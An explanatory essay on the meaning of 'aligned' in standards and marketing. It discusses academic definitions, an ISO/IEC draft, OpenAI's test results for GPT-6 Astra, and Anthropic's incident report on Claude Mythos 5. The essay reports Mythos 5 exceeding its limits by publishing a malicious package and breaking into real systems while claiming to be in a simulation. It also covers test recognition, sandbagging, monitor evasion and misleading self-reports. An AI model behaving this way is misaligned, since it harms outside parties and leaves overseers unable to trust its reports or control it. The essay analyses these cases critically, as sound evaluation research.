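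model M is aligned with object O on behaviours B, as shown by test T

A company that writes "our model is aligned" has filled in only M.

Whom a model is aligned with matters whenever people want different things from it. Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether a rival charges less for a loan. The customer wants an honest comparison, but the bank has told the model not to discuss competitors. If the model declines to answer, it is aligned with the bank's instruction but not with the customer's wish. If it says without checking that no rival is cheaper, it may please the bank and still break the developer's rules on honesty.

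### Intentions, values and specifications

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks its operator likes them is still aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges. This definition specifies whom the AI is aligned with, but it depends on the AI's motives, which an inspector can't observe directly. It would also count an AI as aligned if it was trying to help its operator commit a burglary.

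The philosopher Iason Gabriel took a broader view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible objects of alignment. These can conflict even within one person, as when a smoker asks for cigarettes against their own interests. Gabriel thought that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true moral theory. Such principles would rule out helping the burglar, but an inspector would first need to know what they are.

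A developer's published specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, is much easier to inspect. An auditor can read it and test whether a model follows it. But the developer writes the specification, and a model could follow a bad one perfectly. OpenAI has also revised its Model Spec several times since 2024, so a claim that a model is aligned with a specification needs a date.

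In *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues compared "alignment" to an "empty signifier", political theorists' term for a word that many groups can rally behind because it has so little fixed meaning. This is a harsher criticism than calling alignment essentially contested, since it doesn't assume that people are arguing about a shared ideal. They proposed that researchers state which behaviours they care about and who decides what those behaviours mean. For example, two companies may both train for "harmless" answers, while one gives its raters a definition of harm and the other lets them judge for themselves.

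Later work added more things a model could be aligned with. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) considered models whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population, and reported evidence that standard alignment training may move models away from that spread. The same training could therefore make a model more aligned with a company's raters and less aligned with the public. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a relation between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, and calls an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours one of them over another. For the bank's chatbot, this relation would need a fifth party, the bank, which is neither the developer nor the user.

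### What the draft amendment adds

ISO/IEC's draft amendment on generative AI would add two sentences about alignment to ISO/IEC 22989. The first describes AI alignment as the effort to ensure that how people use an AI system, and the results, "are aligned with the values and expectations of humans" and with human-centred objectives. The second describes "safety alignment" as the part of this work that puts safeguards into the system and its use.

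The first sentence would be circular under ISO's rules if it were a definition, because it explains "alignment" by "aligned" and the draft adds no entry for "aligned". But SC 42 put the sentence in clause 5, which explains concepts, rather than clause 3, which contains the terms and definitions. The draft therefore doesn't make "alignment" a preferred term or deprecate any alternative. Drafters of other standards could still quote the sentence, since it would be the closest thing to a definition of "alignment" in the main AI vocabulary.

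SC 42 could remove the circularity by writing "conform to" instead of "are aligned with", but the object would still be unclear. "Humans" includes both the bank and its customer, and their expectations differ. Values and expectations can also conflict in the same person, since someone may expect a chatbot to flatter them without thinking it should.

Defining alignment as an "endeavour" makes it an activity, so a company could truthfully say that it does AI alignment even if its model behaves badly. The definition works for naming a research team, but it leaves unclear what an "aligned model" is, and a buyer might reasonably assume that the endeavour had succeeded.

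The draft also covers more than most researchers mean by "aligned". If a fraudster uses an obedient model to write convincing letters, the use and its outcomes conflict with human values, even though the model did what its operator wanted. And if safeguards count as alignment, a company could make its system more aligned by adding a filter for bad outputs, without changing the model. OpenAI distinguishes safeguards from alignment, and wrote when it launched its GPT-6 Astra model that monitoring for misalignment "cannot replace alignment".

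The draft was still unpublished in late 2026, so its wording may still change. National bodies finished voting on it in November 2025, and a standards catalogue lists 17 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) supported a request to make the amendment freely available, which would let people who would never pay for a standard read the sentence.

ISO/IEC began work on a second amendment in October 2025, but the amendment's project page gives no scope. Potter (2025), in *Watching the Shift*, lists revisions to ISO/IEC 22989 and the semantics of "agentic AI" among the topics of SC 42's meeting that month. This is only a hint that the amendment might deal with agents, and nothing in it suggests a definition of "aligned".

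### How other official texts handle values

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* has an entry for "human values for AI", which describes values as qualities or conditions that people find good. It adds that building them into a system involves negotiation between different value systems, and it mentions the economic interests behind AI. The four-sentence entry would fail ISO's test for a definition because it couldn't replace its term in a sentence. But readers learn from it that somebody has to choose the values, a point that SC 42's draft leaves out.

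The first edition of that glossary also marked some terms as "pending" because no relevant law or institutional document gave them a fixed definition. Those terms were reviewed again for the second edition. SC 42 could mark "aligned" as pending too, which would tell readers that the committee had considered the word and found it not yet ready to define.

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard for the AI Act, offers a better model for writing claims. It defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a note adds that people evaluate performance in the context of use. The intended purpose includes the specific conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, technical documents and sales materials. Like "aligned", "performance" has meaning only in relation to something else, but this definition specifies what that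 is. Because sales materials count, a company that advertised its chatbot for advising patients could not easily claim later that it had meant the chatbot only for booking appointments.

### What OpenAI measured

Developers rarely define "aligned" when they advertise a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which the company also called "our most aligned model". OpenAI did publish tests to support these claims and compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

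| Behaviour | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | Difficult or impossible hacking tasks | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Causing misaligned outcomes while using a computer | Tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Trying to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | Internal tasks for OpenAI's coding agent | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Making misleading claims about its own abilities | Internal test | 12.2% | 4.2% |

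These are large improvements in things a customer might care about. The results also suggest that by "aligned" OpenAI mostly meant that the model stays within its instructions, avoids unintended damage and tells the truth about itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

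Much less evidence supports the claim about the whole world. In the announcement's table of alignment results, only the computer-use test has figures for another company's models. Three of Anthropic's models had misaligned outcomes in 9.5% to 18.3% of cases, and the table has no result for Google's Gemini. OpenAI made the comparison fairer by running the models with the same generic tools and without its products' extra protections. But OpenAI designed the test, and a rival could test other behaviours and get a different ranking.

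Even "our most aligned model" depends on what counts as alignment. Astra did better than Sol at staying in scope, but OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. A model that did better on every behaviour would rank first under any weighting, but here someone who gave enough weight to monitoring could rank Sol higher. OpenAI listed monitorability separately from alignment, which is defensible, but readers can't tell from the phrase "most aligned" that OpenAI made that choice.

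### What Anthropic called misaligned

Companies use "misaligned" more precisely, usually for something a model has done. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional target. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

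In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. TechSpot reported that the company was also telling the public that its models were not "perfectly aligned". After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned in two ways. The models had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued the task despite the possible harm. Anthropic regretted relying only on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

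The model's behavior was the same in both reports, but Anthropic had changed its view of the cause. Whether "misaligned" fits therefore depends on what a person means by alignment.

| Meaning of "aligned" | Was Mythos 5 aligned when it published the package? |
|---|---|
| Follows the literal instructions | Arguably yes: it kept looking for the hidden text, and the prompt didn't state which systems were off limits |
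| Tries to do what the operator wants | Yes if it sincerely thought the internet was simulated, no if that was an excuse |
| Acts on principles that people could accept as fair | No: it risked serious harm to outsiders and disregarded strong evidence that they were real |
| Follows a published specification | It depends on what the specification requires when a model is unsure whether its surroundings are real |

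"Misaligned" is also easier to support than "aligned". One break-in is enough to show that a model acted against its developer's wishes once, but even many test runs without a violation don't show that it never will. A committee could therefore allow "misaligned action" in incident reports if the writer names the instruction, permission or rule that the action violated.

### Why a good result may not carry over

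Anthropic audited Mythos 5's behaviour before releasing it, but the audit did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model in a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added such a test, but acknowledges that other gaps probably remain. A faulty setup cannot explain every failure, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate case where British government testers had deliberately given it internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

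Models can also recognise tests. The AI news publication Transformer reported that Astra mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be being tested much more often than Sol did, and the true rate may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this limited what it could learn from its tests.

A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let r be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, a its failure rate when it does, and b its failure rate when it doesn't. The failure rate that the testers see is

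f = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test but misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, the testers will see a failure rate of 1%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, its failure rate there will be 9%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look worse than it is. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models behaved harmfully in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might have been more careful with a real company's computers, or they might have called the real internet a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Either way, the test result is hard to apply to ordinary use, and testers can't correct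 for a model's suspicion just by assuming that it behaved better in the test than it normally would.

A model may also underperform on purpose without telling anyone. In September OpenAI reported that Astra could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing, though the researchers had pushed it to evade them. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when asked to carry out sabotage tasks.

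OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall, so these results don't show that it holds back in ordinary work. But if a model did hold back unprompted, its users could easily mistake the poor work for incompetence.

The slogan "our most aligned model" covers every behaviour, including those OpenAI has not tested, and readers cannot tell which ones it has tested.

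### Rewriting "our most aligned model"

A qualified claim would specify which behaviour OpenAI tested. To write one, OpenAI could start with its best result, which is that Astra never went beyond the authorised target in the hacking tasks.

| Part | Question | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Aligned with what? | The limits that the task's authors set on which systems the model may attack |
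| Behaviours | On what? | Staying within those limits when the task is difficult or impossible |
| Test | Shown how? | OpenAI's own test, based partly on an earlier security incident |
| Result | What happened? | Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% |
| Limits | What remains unknown? | How the model behaves on other work, and whether it recognised the test |

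In a report, this could become: "In OpenAI's test of difficult and impossible hacking tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in none of [number] runs, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test does not show how the model behaves on other tasks or when it does not suspect it is being tested."

The claim should include the number of runs because zero failures is stronger evidence when there are more runs. If a model's true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a failure rate of roughly 3/n. Zero failures in 100 runs is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate as high as about 0.3%. These limits apply only to tasks like those in the test. OpenAI should also state whether both models ran without the safeguards in its released products,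 since the sentence reporting the comparison makes this explicit only for Sol.

The qualified claim is two sentences long, while the slogan was four words, and no company will use the longer version in advertising. ISO's usual remedy is to give the full form once and then use a short one. That could work in a technical file if the short form were something like "stayed in scope on the hacking test". "Aligned" would be a bad short form because it omits the object again.

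A committee would also have to stop companies from choosing only flattering tests. OpenAI, for example, could make an accurate, qualified claim about scope and leave out monitorability. A standard could require every developer to report on the same few behaviours, including whether the model obeys limits, admits when it has failed and works as hard as it appears to. The list would still reflect somebody's view of what matters, but readers could see what was chosen and compare models on the same behaviours.

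### When "aligned" refers to goals

Researchers who follow Christiano's definition could object that the qualified claim leaves out what the model is trying to do. Two models might get the same score on every test, one because it aims to respect the limits people set and the other because it learned in training that it loses points if it is caught breaking them. The qualified claims about them would be identical. If a standard described only behaviour, its readers might forget that this difference exists.

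The difference matters in practice because a model's goals affect what it will do in situations nobody has tested. The first model would probably stay in scope when no one was watching, and the second might not. Testers can try to tell the two apart by varying whether the model thinks someone is watching. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when it was told no outside observer would see its answers. But a capable model may not believe what testers tell it, so finding no difference would be weak evidence of good goals.

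Anthropic also used other methods to check whether Mythos 5 believed its repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Its researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had no meaningful effect on the model's actions, although the model stopped when the evidence became unmistakable. The researchers also showed single outputs from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system. Analysis of the model's internal activity "weakly" suggested that some of its statements did not match its internal state.

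Together these findings make it doubtful that Mythos 5 sincerely believed in the simulation. Reaching them required a detailed investigation of a known incident, and they still don't identify the model's goals. A buyer who reads "aligned" in a product description has no reason to think anyone investigated the model that closely.

So the adjective "aligned" on its own would be a poor way to preserve the idea. A standard could keep "alignment" as the name of a research aim that includes a model's goals, just as ISO and IEC's Guide 51 keeps the noun "safety". It could also require compliance files to list evidence about goals on a separate line, with the method and the strength of the result, though for most products today the accurate entry might be "not tested".
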